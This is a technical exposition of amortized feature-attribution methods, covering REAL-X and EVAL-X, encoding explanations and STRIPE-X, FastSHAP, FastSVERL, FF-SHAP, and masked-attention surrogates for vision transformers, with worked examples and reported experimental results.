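The output for $x_1=1$ is correct because the selector's decision to reveal $x_1$ depended only on $x_1$, which the predictor also receives. So the probability of choosing S may depend on the values in S, but must not depend on hidden values that affect f. Drawing masks independently of x satisfies this condition for every subset.

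The same error can occur without a selector. Hospital records already have gaps, and doctors are more likely to order a troponin test when they suspect heart disease. If an analyst trained a surrogate with these gaps as its masks, a visible troponin value would signal the doctor's suspicion as well as the test result.

### REAL-X and EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues keep the selector but stop its masks from influencing the predictor. In their method, *REAL-X*, the predictor trains only on random masks R, which keep each feature with probability one half:

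$$\max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[\log g_y(x_R)\bigr]$$

The selector maximises the same penalised objective as in INVASE, but this objective no longer changes the weights of g. If the selector reveals height for pneumonia and hair colour for a cold, the predictor returns the probability of pneumonia given that height, which is close to the average for all patients. Signalling the diagnosis through the choice of feature therefore doesn't improve the objective, so the selector has to select features whose values predict the diagnosis.

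By default, REAL-X updates the predictor and the selector with every batch of data. One can also finish training the predictor first, and Jethani and colleagues found that the two schedules performed similarly. The result depends on which masks the predictor trains on, not on the order of training.

*EVAL-X* is a separate evaluator model that is trained in the same way as the REAL-X predictor and scores the explanations of any method. It receives only the selected features, and its accuracy measures how well their values predict the class. One common alternative feeds the masked inputs to the original model, which was not trained on such inputs. Another, ROAR, trains a new model on inputs masked by the explanation method, so that model can also learn the code.

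In these experiments, the REAL-X predictor and EVAL-X both train on recorded labels, so they describe the data rather than a particular model f. Jethani and colleagues also allow the labels to come from a trained model, which makes EVAL-X a subset surrogate trained on subsets drawn by coin toss.

### Experiments on synthetic data, digits and X-rays

Jethani and colleagues compare REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and *BASE-X*, a control that uses REAL-X's optimiser and penalty but trains the predictor on the selector's masks. Any difference in results between REAL-X and BASE-X should therefore come from the masks used to train the predictor.

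The synthetic data have eleven normally distributed features. The sign of the eleventh determines which of two formulas generates the label, and each formula uses its own two to four features. On three such datasets, REAL-X selected the eleventh feature for every input, while the joint methods selected it for between 24 and 62 per cent of inputs. In theory the joint methods should never have selected it. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete optimisation in INVASE and to feature limits that allowed L2X to select more features than necessary. REAL-X also found at least 93 per cent of all relevant features, while no joint method exceeded 87 per cent. But up to 11 per cent of its selections were irrelevant, compared with at most about 3 per cent for INVASE and BASE-X.

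Because the inputs had only eleven features, Jethani and colleagues could check EVAL-X against 2,048 separate networks, one for each subset. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. EVAL-X gave lower scores than the separate networks for every method, by at most 0.027. These differences directly measure the effect of sharing one network across subsets, which was small here, but the gaps between methods were small too. On one dataset, EVAL-X scored L2X just above INVASE (0.742 against 0.740), while the separate networks scored it below INVASE (0.759 against 0.767).

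The differences on MNIST are much larger. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting with the fewest pixels that kept accuracy within 5 per cent of the 97.8 per cent that a network reached with the full image.

| Method | Masks used to train the predictor | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | Random | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | From the selector | 92.8% | 56.9% |
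| INVASE | From the selector | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | From the selector | 96.0% | 11.4% |

L2X's accuracy of 11.4 per cent is about what a network would get by always answering 1, the most common digit in the test set. BASE-X encoded some 1s and 7s by revealing few or no pixels.

These scores warrant some caution because coin-toss masks almost always leave about half the pixels visible, so EVAL-X practically never trained on images with a single visible pixel. Its score for L2X therefore relies on extrapolation, although no single pixel could identify a digit reliably. The comparison also favors REAL-X, whose selector trains against a near-copy of the evaluator. Even so, REAL-X's accuracy drops by seven points when EVAL-X replaces its own predictor, probably because the selector exploits some errors peculiar to the predictor it trained with.

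The third test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them showing an enlarged heart. A network given the full image reached 78.0 per cent accuracy. The joint methods' own predictors came within 5 points of this, but EVAL-X reached only 52 to 54 per cent with their selections, which is close to chance. It was more accurate with REAL-X's selections. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57). The ranking shows that REAL-X's selections make medical sense, which is useful for explaining the data. But if a model used the wrong parts of the image, a correct explanation of that model would look wrong to a radiologist.

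### Encoding that random masks miss

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, set out to obtain high EVAL-X scores on film reviews with explanations that merely encode a predicted label. One method reveals the words in the review that are most typical of the predicted label in the training data. Another trains several imitations of the evaluator and reveals words that make them return that label. With enough words revealed, both methods scored almost as well as the original classifier did with the full review.

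EVAL-X can't detect this because the selected words do support the label. Take the sentence "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", adapted from an example by Puli and colleagues. A selector can use "not great" to classify the review as negative and then reveal only "terrible", which is generally a stronger sign of a negative review. EVAL-X correctly returns a high probability of a negative review given the word "terrible". Its input doesn't show that "terrible" describes the day, or that the selector chose the word for its effect on the prediction.

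Puli and colleagues turn this into a definition. An explanation *encodes* if, for selections that occur with positive probability,

$$p(y\mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose }S)\neq p(y\mid x_S)$$

When the target is the class probability, this is equivalent to a non-zero covariance in the earlier formula for at least one class. It happens only if the visible values don't already determine the selection and the selection adds information about the label. A selector that always reveals the same features never encodes, and neither does one that chooses purely at random.

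They then define two standards for an evaluation method. A *weak detector* never gives its highest possible score to an encoding explanation. A *strong detector* ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. ROAR is not even a weak detector, but they prove that EVAL-X is one when scored by log-likelihood. An explanation gets the maximum EVAL-X score only if the visible values predict the label as well as the complete input does, so the choice of features can't add any information about the label.

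EVAL-X is not a strong detector, as an example with three random bits a, b and c shows. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The table gives the scores of a perfect evaluator, with the accuracies calculated from the same probabilities:

| Revealed features | Encodes? | Average log-likelihood | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and the bit it points to | No | −0.33 | 90% |
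| Only the bit that c points to | Yes | −0.44 | 90% |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | 70% |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | 50% |

An explanation that hides c but encodes it in the selection ranks above two that don't encode anything. When it shows that a is 1, the evaluator gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7, but the true probability is 0.9 given the reason the selector chose a. This keeps the log-likelihood below its maximum but doesn't lower the accuracy, because 0.7 and 0.9 lead to the same prediction. AUROC is also the same with and without c. Jethani and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC, so the encoding would not be detectable from their scores in this example.

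REAL-X has the same weakness. Puli and colleagues allowed it to select only one feature in a similar simulation. For at least 80 per cent of inputs, it revealed the bit that the switch pointed to and left out the switch. They also built images from four patches, in which a colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X revealed the relevant animal and never the colour. Random training masks prevent the predictor from decoding the selection, but the selector can still base its choice on features it doesn't reveal.

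REAL-X's perfect record on the synthetic data therefore depended on how many features it could select under the penalty λ. In the three-bit example, adding c raises the log-likelihood by about 0.12, so if λ is larger than that, dropping c improves REAL-X's objective.

### Measuring what the selection reveals

To get a strong detector, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score. Their measure, *STRIPE-X*, is

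$$\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I(E_S;\,y\mid x_S)\bigr]$$

where $E_S$ records whether the selector chose S, and I is the mutual information, or how much $E_S$ reveals about the label once the visible values are known. The second term is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. An analyst can estimate it by training another network to predict the selection from the visible values, once with the label as an extra input and once without, and comparing the results.

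With α set to 20, STRIPE-X ranked the non-encoding explanations above the encoding ones in the simulations and on the animal images. On the images, the explanation that hid the colour had a better EVAL-X score than one that always revealed the same animal patch (−0.41 against −0.61). STRIPE-X reversed the order, scoring them −0.87 and −0.61 respectively. The proof of strong detection lets α depend on the explanations being compared. An explanation that leaks very little needs a very large α, so no fixed value is certain to detect every encoding explanation.

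Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to a language model, Llama 3, which had to judge short film reviews and list every word it had relied on. Each review described a day with one adjective and a film with another, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. For more than 70 per cent of reviews, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied. The score was −2.78, far below −0.69, the lowest possible score for an honest explanation in this task.

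Both measures depend on a well-trained evaluator. Puli and colleagues describe an evaluator that wrongly treats one irrelevant feature as proof of class 1 and another as proof of class 0. A selector that knows the class can then get a perfect EVAL-X score by revealing the feature that the evaluator associates with that class.

A Shapley value uses no selector, because it weights the subsets in the same way for every input. But many evaluations keep only the features with the largest attributions and use a surrogate to predict the output from those. This step is a selection, because the ranking depends on the complete input, and Puli and colleagues include such shortened Shapley rankings among the explanations their definition covers. A high score for the top ten features shows that their values predict the output well, but features outside the top ten may have determined which ones were selected.

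## FastSHAP: the surrogate as a training target for a network that outputs attributions

A REAL-X selector explains a prediction in a single run, but it outputs only a list of features. FastSHAP (Jethani et al., ICLR 2022) also needs a single run, and it gives every feature a Shapley value. It first trains a subset surrogate g of the original model f, then an *explainer network* that takes a complete input and outputs its attributions. The explainer learns from the surrogate's outputs, so its training doesn't require precomputed Shapley values.

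### From surrogate to explainer

The first stage trains the surrogate g to minimise the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S))$ over inputs x and subsets S drawn from the Shapley kernel. The best g therefore returns the conditional expectation of each of f's class probabilities given the features in S.

Jethani and colleagues fill missing inputs with a mask value outside the range of the data, so that it can't be confused with a real value. Their paper doesn't specify the number. For images, the surrogate is an unmodified ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. It has no extra input channels for mask bits, so the mask value has to be a colour. Zero would meet the out-of-range requirement only if the software inserts it after subtracting the average colour, as explained earlier. Anyone who reuses the published code should check the mask value and when it is inserted before relying on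 the surrogate.

The second stage builds on Kernel SHAP, which looks for d numbers such that, for each subset S, the numbers of the visible features add up to about v(S) − v(∅). If features interact, no choice fits every subset exactly. The best compromise under the Shapley kernel is the Shapley values, provided that all d numbers together add up to v(D) − v(∅). Kernel SHAP solves this fitting problem from scratch for every prediction. FastSHAP uses the same criterion as the training loss of the explainer network φ:

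$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_y\,\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\Bigl(g_y(x_S)-g_y(x_\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $g_y(x_S)$ is the surrogate's probability for class y when only the features in S are visible, and $g_y(x_\varnothing)$ is its probability when no features are. Each training step takes an input, a class and a subset, and runs the surrogate on that subset. It then keeps the surrogate's weights fixed and adjusts the explainer so that the attributions for the visible features add up more closely to the change in the surrogate's output from $g_y(x_\varnothing)$ to $g_y(x_S)$.

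One subset gives little information about d attributions, so training steps that use only one are very noisy. Jethani and colleagues therefore use 32 to 64 subsets per input for tabular data and calculate the loss for all classes at once. They also pair each subset with its complement, so that every feature is visible in exactly one of the two. Using more subsets and pairing them both made the attributions more accurate.

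### Making the attributions add up

The loss doesn't force the attributions to add up to v(D) − v(∅). In the two-feature model from the earlier sections, the values for the input (1,1) are 0.48 with no feature visible, 0.82 with the first, 0.78 with the second and 0.9 with both. With two features, sampling from the Shapley kernel gives only the two subsets with one visible feature, so the loss is lowest when the attributions are 0.34 and 0.30. These add up to 0.64, but v(D) − v(∅) is only 0.42.

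The correction splits the difference equally among the features:

$$\phi_i\leftarrow\phi_i+\frac{1}{d}\Bigl(v(D)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_j\Bigr)$$

In the example it subtracts 0.11 from each attribution, which leaves 0.23 and 0.19, the exact Shapley values. This works for any number of features because the Shapley kernel treats all features alike, so requiring the correct total shifts every attribution in the best solution by the same amount. An ideal explainer therefore gives the same attributions whether the correction is applied during training or afterwards.

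In practice, the correction brought FastSHAP's attributions closer to the reference values on a table of census data. The average distance was 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 when Jethani and colleagues applied it only after training, and 0.023 when they also applied it during training. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared errors over all features. They also tried penalizing incorrect totals instead, but this generally made the attributions less accurate. They prove that the correction can never move the attributions further from the Shapley values of v. The correction needs only one extra run of g per input, because v(∅) is the same for every input.

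FastSHAP omits the correction for images. Without it, even an ideal explainer's attributions would be off by the same amount for every patch in an image. This doesn't change how the patches rank, and the image tests below depend only on that ranking. But an analyst who wants to read the attributions as shares of the prediction should restore the correction.

### Kernel SHAP with and without the surrogate

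FastSHAP replaces both the value function of ordinary Kernel SHAP and its procedure for turning values into attributions. To separate the effects of these two changes, Jethani and colleagues also ran Kernel SHAP with two value functions. One applied the unchanged classifier f to images with the missing patches set to zero, and the other used the surrogate.

Jethani and colleagues tested the methods on two image collections with ten classes each, CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small images, and Imagenette, which has about 13,000 larger ones. Each method assigned attributions to a 14 by 14 grid of patches. For 1,000 images, they revealed the patches from highest to lowest attribution and recorded how often an evaluator model predicted the class that f had predicted for the full image. The average over all stages is the *inclusion score*, and higher is better. For the *exclusion score*, they removed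 the highest-ranked patches first, so lower is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 inclusion | CIFAR-10 exclusion | Imagenette inclusion | Imagenette exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, zeros fed to f | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Kernel SHAP, surrogate | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| FastSHAP | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| GradCAM | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

Replacing the zero-filled classifier with the surrogate improved all four Kernel SHAP scores, by 0.05 to 0.10. The 95 per cent confidence intervals of the two versions don't overlap for any of the four scores. The improvement also appeared when Jethani and colleagues measured the evaluator's log-odds instead of its accuracy.

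However, the surrogate differs from f in two ways. It was trained on incomplete images, and it estimates the average of f's output over plausible contents of the missing patches. We can't tell from the scores how much each difference contributes. The evaluator is also a subset surrogate, trained in the same way except for its subset distribution, so it somewhat favors attributions that come from a surrogate. The experiment is therefore evidence that the surrogate is better than zero filling for finding patches that matter to another surrogate, but weaker evidence that it is better for finding patches that matter to f.

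The gap between FastSHAP and Kernel SHAP on the surrogate is harder to interpret. Both methods estimate Shapley values for the same kind of surrogate, so if both were exact, they would rank the patches in the same order and score the same. But on CIFAR-10, Kernel SHAP was clearly better on inclusion (0.86 against 0.78) and FastSHAP on exclusion (0.42 against 0.54, where lower is better). At least one of them must be far from the exact values.

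Kernel SHAP estimates 196 attributions separately for each image from a limited number of subsets, and its pictures look noisy. FastSHAP shares its weights across all training images, which averages out much of the noise but can also blur features specific to one image. Its pictures highlight the main object more consistently. Jethani and colleagues conclude that FastSHAP is the most versatile method because it does well on both scores. Those results are a reasonable basis for choosing a method, but they don't show that FastSHAP's attributions are closer to the Shapley values.

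GradCAM, which uses the classifier's gradients and needs no training, came within 0.01 of FastSHAP's exclusion score on Imagenette. When Jethani and colleagues used log-odds, GradCAM scored slightly better than FastSHAP on that test, though the confidence intervals overlap. GradCAM's inclusion scores were lower than FastSHAP's on both datasets.

### Training time and explanation time

Jethani and colleagues report the following times in minutes, using one graphics card and eight processor cores:

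| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training the surrogate | 362 | 73 |
| Training for FastSHAP | 694 | 146 |
| Explaining 1,000 images with Kernel SHAP, zeros fed to f | 454 | 1,090 |
| Explaining 1,000 images with Kernel SHAP, surrogate | 460 | 586 |
| Explaining 1,000 images with GradCAM | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Explaining 1,000 images with FastSHAP | 0.04 | 0.04 |

FastSHAP takes about 2.4 milliseconds per image after training, while Kernel SHAP on the surrogate takes 28 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. The timings are somewhat rough. On Imagenette, Kernel SHAP took almost twice as long with f as with the surrogate, even though the two have the same architecture, and the paper gives no reason.

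The extra training is worthwhile only if an analyst needs many explanations. Jethani and colleagues don't state whether FastSHAP's 694 minutes of training include the 362 spent on the surrogate. If they do, FastSHAP takes less total time than running Kernel SHAP on the surrogate once there are more than about 720 CIFAR-10 images to explain. If they don't, the threshold is about 1,500. For Imagenette the thresholds are 125 and 250. For fifty images, it is faster to train only the surrogate and run Kernel SHAP on it. An application that must explain every prediction as it is made has few options besides training an explainer or using gradients.

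FastSHAP still beat most of the other methods on both scores when trained on a quarter of the Imagenette training data, and it remained competitive with a tenth, or roughly 950 images.

### Two sources of error

FastSHAP's attributions can be wrong because the explainer hasn't learned the surrogate's Shapley values, or because the surrogate hasn't learned the conditional expectation μ. The total error is the sum of the two:

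$$\hat\phi-\phi(\mu)=\underbrace{\hat\phi-\phi(g)}_{\text{explainer error}}+\underbrace{\phi(g)-\phi(\mu)}_{\text{surrogate error}}$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the explainer's output and $\phi(g)$ and $\phi(\mu)$ are the exact Shapley values for the surrogate and for the conditional expectation.

Jethani and colleagues measured accuracy on four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features: the census data, a bank's marketing campaign, company bankruptcies and online news articles. They ran Kernel SHAP until its estimates stopped changing and used the results as "ground truth". In the main experiments, they ran Kernel SHAP on the surrogate, so the test measures only the explainer's error. If the surrogate were wrong, the reference values would contain the same mistake, and an explainer that matched them exactly would score zero error.

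On this measure, ordinary Kernel SHAP needed at least 600 runs of the surrogate per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and up to 2,000 on some tabular datasets. The most efficient sampling method, which adds features in random order and then in the reverse order, needed at least 200. With more runs, sampling can exceed FastSHAP's accuracy, which is fixed once training ends. Results on the marketing data were similar when Jethani and colleagues replaced the surrogate with marginal removal or fixed fill-in values, so the second stage works with other value functions too.

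The surrogate error could easily be as large as the explainer error. In the two-feature example, returning 0.85 instead of 0.82 for one subset moves the Shapley values by a distance of 0.021, about the same as the 0.023 that FastSHAP reached on the census data. The comparison is loose because the census data have twelve features, but it shows that a small mistake in g is enough to produce an error of that size. The original models for the census and bankruptcy data were tree ensembles, whose outputs jump at every split. Their surrogates were neural networks with two or three layers of 128 units, which can only approximate those jumps.

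An analyst can easily check part of the surrogate error by comparing f(x) with v(D), g's output on the complete input. FastSHAP's corrected attributions add up to v(D) − v(∅), so a large gap means that they divide up a prediction that f did not make. The Shapley kernel never draws complete inputs, so g has to extrapolate to them, although only from subsets that lack very few features. Using f(x) in place of v(D) in the correction gives the right total but does not fix errors in the other values of v.

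### Measuring both errors in small games

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes experiments that separate the two errors. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each state of its environment. Its *policy* gives every action a probability, which takes the place of f, and the features describe the state. The paper's method, *FastSVERL*, first trains a surrogate of the policy with squared error and an out-of-range code, then trains an explainer with FastSHAP's loss. The final correction uses the policy's actual output for v(D), so the attributions add up to the real change in probability.

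Some of the environments are small enough to calculate every conditional expectation exactly. One is a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with two-letter codes and two guesses, which has eight features and 53 states. One explainer was trained on the exact values and another on the surrogate's values. When both were compared with the exact Shapley values, the explainer trained on the surrogate was less accurate. The same was true in a larger Mastermind game with 15 features and more than 100,000 states, which is about the limit for exact calculation.

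In Mastermind games with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, only the training losses are available. The losses settled at similar levels in repeated runs, and the number of training updates hardly grew with the size of the game. As the paper acknowledges, a low explainer loss in these games means the explainer has learned to explain the surrogate's approximations, which may not be the true values.

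In reinforcement learning, the conditional expectation is an average over the states that the current agent visits, so a surrogate trained on states from an earlier version of the agent estimates a different average. In the small Mastermind game, surrogates trained on such old states were less accurate. Giving more weight to actions that the current policy favours reduced the error, but training on states from the current agent still worked better. When the agent and the explanation models trained side by side, the explainer's error rose sharply each time the agent's behaviour changed quickly. The error stayed relatively low when the explanation models were updated at least ten times for every update of the agent. This problem is easy to overlook with a fixed dataset, but a surrogate for a hospital model also has it if the patient population changes after training.

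### Training the explainer without a surrogate

Since the surrogate adds an error of its own, it is natural to ask whether the explainer needs it. The same squared-error argument that lets g learn a mean from single outputs of f also applies to the explainer. FastSVERL's second version removes the surrogate and draws its targets as follows:

1. Take the state x to be explained and draw a subset S from the Shapley kernel.
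2. Find the recorded states that have the same values as x for every feature in S.
3. Pick one of them, x′, at random.
4. Use f(x′) in place of v(S) in the explainer's loss.

The value v(∅) is the average of f over all recorded states, which one can calculate once and reuse.

As in the earlier proof, the noise in f(x′) only adds a variance term to the expected loss, and that term doesn't depend on the network being trained. The rest is FastSHAP's loss with the exact v(S), so using single samples makes each training step noisier but doesn't change what the explainer converges to.

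The explainer can't be trained with f(x) as its target, although the surrogate g can. g doesn't receive the hidden features, so it has to give one answer for all the inputs that share the visible ones. The explainer receives the whole of x, so it doesn't have to average over other inputs. For a given x, the target f(x) would be the same for every subset, including subsets that lack the most important feature. The explainer would learn that any single feature is enough to produce the full prediction, and after the correction it would give all features equal credit.

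In the two-feature model, the input (1,0) has a prediction of 0.5, only 0.02 above the average. Its correct Shapley values are 0.33 and −0.31, because the first feature raises the prediction and the second lowers it by almost as much. With f(x) as the target, each feature would get 0.01. FastSVERL's samples give targets that average to the correct 0.82 when only $x_1=1$ is visible.

In the Mastermind game with 53 states, the explainer trained on single samples was as accurate as one trained on exact values. It reached that accuracy before the surrogate version had finished training its surrogate, so the total training time fell by about half. The surrogate version ended with a larger error. Results were similar in the larger game with exact values and in a tiny grid world. Surprisingly, the explainer learned slightly more slowly from exact values than from single samples. The paper suggests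 that the noise in single samples keeps the explainer from fitting individual batches too closely, but doesn't test this. The training settings weren't tuned, so a better surrogate might have reduced the gap in accuracy.

The potential saving is larger in big games. In the three largest Mastermind games, the surrogate of the policy took 1.1 to 1.3 million updates to converge and the explainer took 0.7 to 0.8 million, so the surrogate accounted for about 60 per cent of the updates. But these experiments used only the surrogate version.

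Sampling saves little computation when explaining how each feature affects the agent's expected total reward instead of its choice of action. Each subset then corresponds to a slightly different agent that lacks some information in a single state, and estimating that agent's reward requires separate reinforcement learning. Single samples can replace the policy's surrogate in this procedure, but that surrogate accounts for only a small part of the computation.

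### When matching inputs run out

The method depends on finding recorded states that match x on the visible features. The state x always matches itself. If no other state matches, the sample is f(x), and the target gives every feature equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same failure when they averaged over diabetes patients whose values were nearly all unique.

Matches quickly become rare as more features become visible. In a table with a million rows and 30 independent yes/no features, each evenly split, an input has on average about one other match when 20 features are visible and 0.03 when 25 are. With continuous measurements or image patches, there would usually be no other match with even one feature visible. Correlated features make matches more common, and a game that often returns to the same positions is close to ideal. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement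 Learning* states that the approach extends directly to supervised learning. The mathematics does extend, but the paper's experiments cover only games and grid worlds. For sparse data, it suggests a generative model of the missing features instead, which again requires training a second network.

If the goal is to estimate the conditional expectation, a surrogate is hard to replace for images and most tables of measurements because it doesn't need examples that exactly match the given feature values.

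Marginal removal doesn't require data rows that match x on the features in S. An analyst can replace the features of x outside S with values from one random row of the data, run f on the result and use the output as the training target. On average this target equals the marginal v(S), so the explainer should converge to marginal Shapley values without a surrogate or averaging over a hundred background rows at each step.

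Using single samples also works only when v(S) is a plain average of f's outputs. It doesn't work when v(S) is the log-odds of the conditional probability, because averaging the log-odds of single samples gives a different number, as shown earlier. With a surrogate, g has already done the averaging, so one can take the log-odds of its output.

### FF-SHAP: training on finished Shapley values

In *Fast Approximation of Shapley Values with Limited Data*, Alkhatib and Boström train the explainer on converged estimates rather than single samples. Their method, FF-SHAP, first runs Kernel SHAP to convergence on every training input, then trains the explainer to reproduce the results. Unlike FastSHAP, it also gives the explainer f's prediction as an input and uses one minus the *cosine similarity* as the loss. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of attributions match in direction, regardless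 of their magnitude.

They argue that ordinary distance can be misleading. If the correct attributions are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.10, the estimates 0.30, 0.45 and 0.20 have the right order and roughly the right proportions. The estimates 0.01, −0.01 and 0 have neither, but they are closer to the correct values because they are small.

Alkhatib and Boström compared the methods on ten tables, with XGBoost tree ensembles as the original models. Their score is Spearman's rank correlation with the Kernel SHAP values, which is 1 when two methods rank the features identically and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. They also trained FF-SHAP with squared error, which shows how much the new loss contributes:

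| Dataset | FastSHAP | FF-SHAP with squared error | FF-SHAP with cosine loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC1 | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.723 |
| PC2 | 0.299 | 0.430 | 0.588 |
| Churn | 0.311 | 0.404 | 0.534 |
| Electricity | 0.625 | 0.725 | 0.702 |
| Elevators | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.855 |
| Average of all ten | 0.600 | 0.659 | 0.743 |

FF-SHAP scored higher than FastSHAP on every table, but the margin was large on only three. More than half of the average gain comes from the cosine loss. On MC1, using finished Shapley values made hardly any difference until Alkhatib and Boström also changed the loss. Adding the prediction as an input raised the average only from 0.735 to 0.743. With only 15 per cent of the training data, FF-SHAP scored higher than FastSHAP on seven of the ten tables, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

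Part of FastSHAP's deficit may come from the choice of value function. FF-SHAP applies Kernel SHAP to the original model, and the paper doesn't specify how it treats missing features. If it used marginal removal while FastSHAP learned from a conditional surrogate, the two would rank correlated features differently even if neither made errors. A fairer test would use the same value function for both explainers.

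The cosine loss also ignores the size of the attributions. Multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the loss, so the output no longer shows by how many percentage points a feature raised the prediction. Rank correlation doesn't detect this problem because it ignores size too. Rescaling the attributions to the correct total helps only if they don't nearly cancel. Suppose an explainer returns 0.34 and −0.31 for the input (1,0), where the correct values are 0.33 and −0.31. The total should be 0.02 but is 0.03, so rescaling would shrink both attributions by a third.

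Precomputed Shapley values are practical training targets for small tabular datasets, but less so for images. At the speed Jethani and colleagues measured for Kernel SHAP on the surrogate, explaining all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take 16 days, and explaining 15 per cent of them would take more than two days. The measured runs used the software's default number of subsets, and their noisy results suggest that convergence would take much longer.

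Using noisy estimates of the Shapley values as targets would take less compute. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* cites *Stochastic Amortization*, a 2024 paper by Covert and colleagues, for training explainers this way. With squared error, the noise averages out as long as the estimates are right on average. The noise may not average out with the cosine loss, which scales every target to the same length before averaging. A very noisy estimate then counts as much as a precise one, and the average direction can differ from that of the true Shapley values. An analyst who uses FF-SHAP's loss therefore also needs its compute-intensive targets.

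## Vision transformers: zeroed image patches compared with masked attention

The image surrogate in FastSHAP was a convolutional network, which needs a colour for every pixel, including the missing ones. A vision transformer can also run with some patches left out. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, compared filling in the missing patches with leaving them out, and found that the two work about equally well as long as the network has trained on incomplete images.

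### Removing a patch from a transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear layer turns the 768 colour values of each patch into an embedding, and the network adds a *position embedding* that encodes where the patch was, giving one token per patch. An extra *class token* starts with no image content and collects information from the patches. The last layer calculates the class probabilities from this token.

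Tokens exchange information in *self-attention* layers. Each token i has a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a content vector $u_i$ (usually called its "value", which has nothing to do with v(S)). The layer then gives token i a weighted sum of all the content vectors:

$$\sum_j w_{ij}u_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{a_{il}}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt h}$$

Here h is the length of the query and key vectors. The middle formula, the *softmax*, turns the scores $a_{ij}$ into positive weights that add up to 1.

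If we set a patch's pixels to zero, the patch still becomes a token, and other tokens still give it weight. They also give it weight if we set its embedding to zero. Its attention score in the first layer is then 0 (ignoring bias terms), but $e^0$ is 1, so the zeroed patch still takes a share of the weight. Attention masking sets the score to minus infinity before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, the masked patch gets no weight, and the visible patches share all the weight.

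Suppose the class token has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three patches A, B and C, and we want to remove A:

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Embedding of A set to zero | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| A blocked before the softmax | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| A blocked after the softmax | 0 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The order matters because blocking A after the softmax, as in the last row, leaves weights that add up to only 0.335 and still lets A affect the output. If A's score had been 0 instead of 2, B and C would have kept weights of 0.576 and 0.212. This version therefore fails the condition from the first section that a removed input must not influence the prediction.

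Covert and colleagues block attention to hidden patches before the softmax in every attention layer, because a single unmasked layer could copy information from a hidden patch into the visible tokens. The network's other layers process each token separately, so they can't mix in hidden content. The prediction is therefore the same as with the dropped-token method described earlier, in which the network receives only the visible tokens. Keeping the hidden tokens in place is convenient because every image in a batch then has the same number of tokens. If no patch is visible, only the class token remains, and every image gets the same prediction, as v(∅) requires.

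### Fine-tuning the classifier into a surrogate

An ordinary classifier f can run with masked attention, but it wasn't trained on images with missing patches. Covert and colleagues therefore fine-tune a copy of f on incomplete images to get the subset surrogate g. The loss is the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S))$, so the best g again returns the conditional expectation of f's class probabilities. For each image, they draw the number of visible patches uniformly from 0 to 196 and then choose a random set of that size. Training includes the complete image and the empty one, each about once in 197 draws, whereas FastSHAP's Shapley kernel excludes both.

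Starting from f also means that the surrogate reproduces f exactly before fine-tuning when all patches are visible, because masked attention then changes nothing. Fine-tuning only has to adapt it to missing patches. Covert and colleagues used 50 passes through the data, or about 470,000 combinations of an image and a subset for the 9,469 training images of Imagenette. This approach requires the weights of f, so if f runs on someone else's server, the surrogate has to start from a different pretrained network.

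### The patch-removal test

To compare ways of removing patches, Covert and colleagues trained a vision transformer on each of three datasets: Imagenette, MURA (X-rays of bones and joints, labelled normal or abnormal) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs). They then removed random patches and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the full and incomplete images.

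Five of the seven variants used the classifier without fine-tuning. They masked attention before the softmax, masked it after the softmax, set pixels to zero, set embeddings to zero, or inserted random patches from the dataset. The other two were fine-tuned surrogates, one with masked attention and one with zeroed pixels.

With less than a quarter of the patches missing, divergence rose only slightly for most variants, especially on Imagenette, where the objects are large. As more patches were removed, the predictions of the classifiers without fine-tuning moved further from the original ones. The two surrogates performed about equally well and had the lowest divergence at every level of deletion on all three datasets. The results were similar when Covert and colleagues measured accuracy against the true labels.

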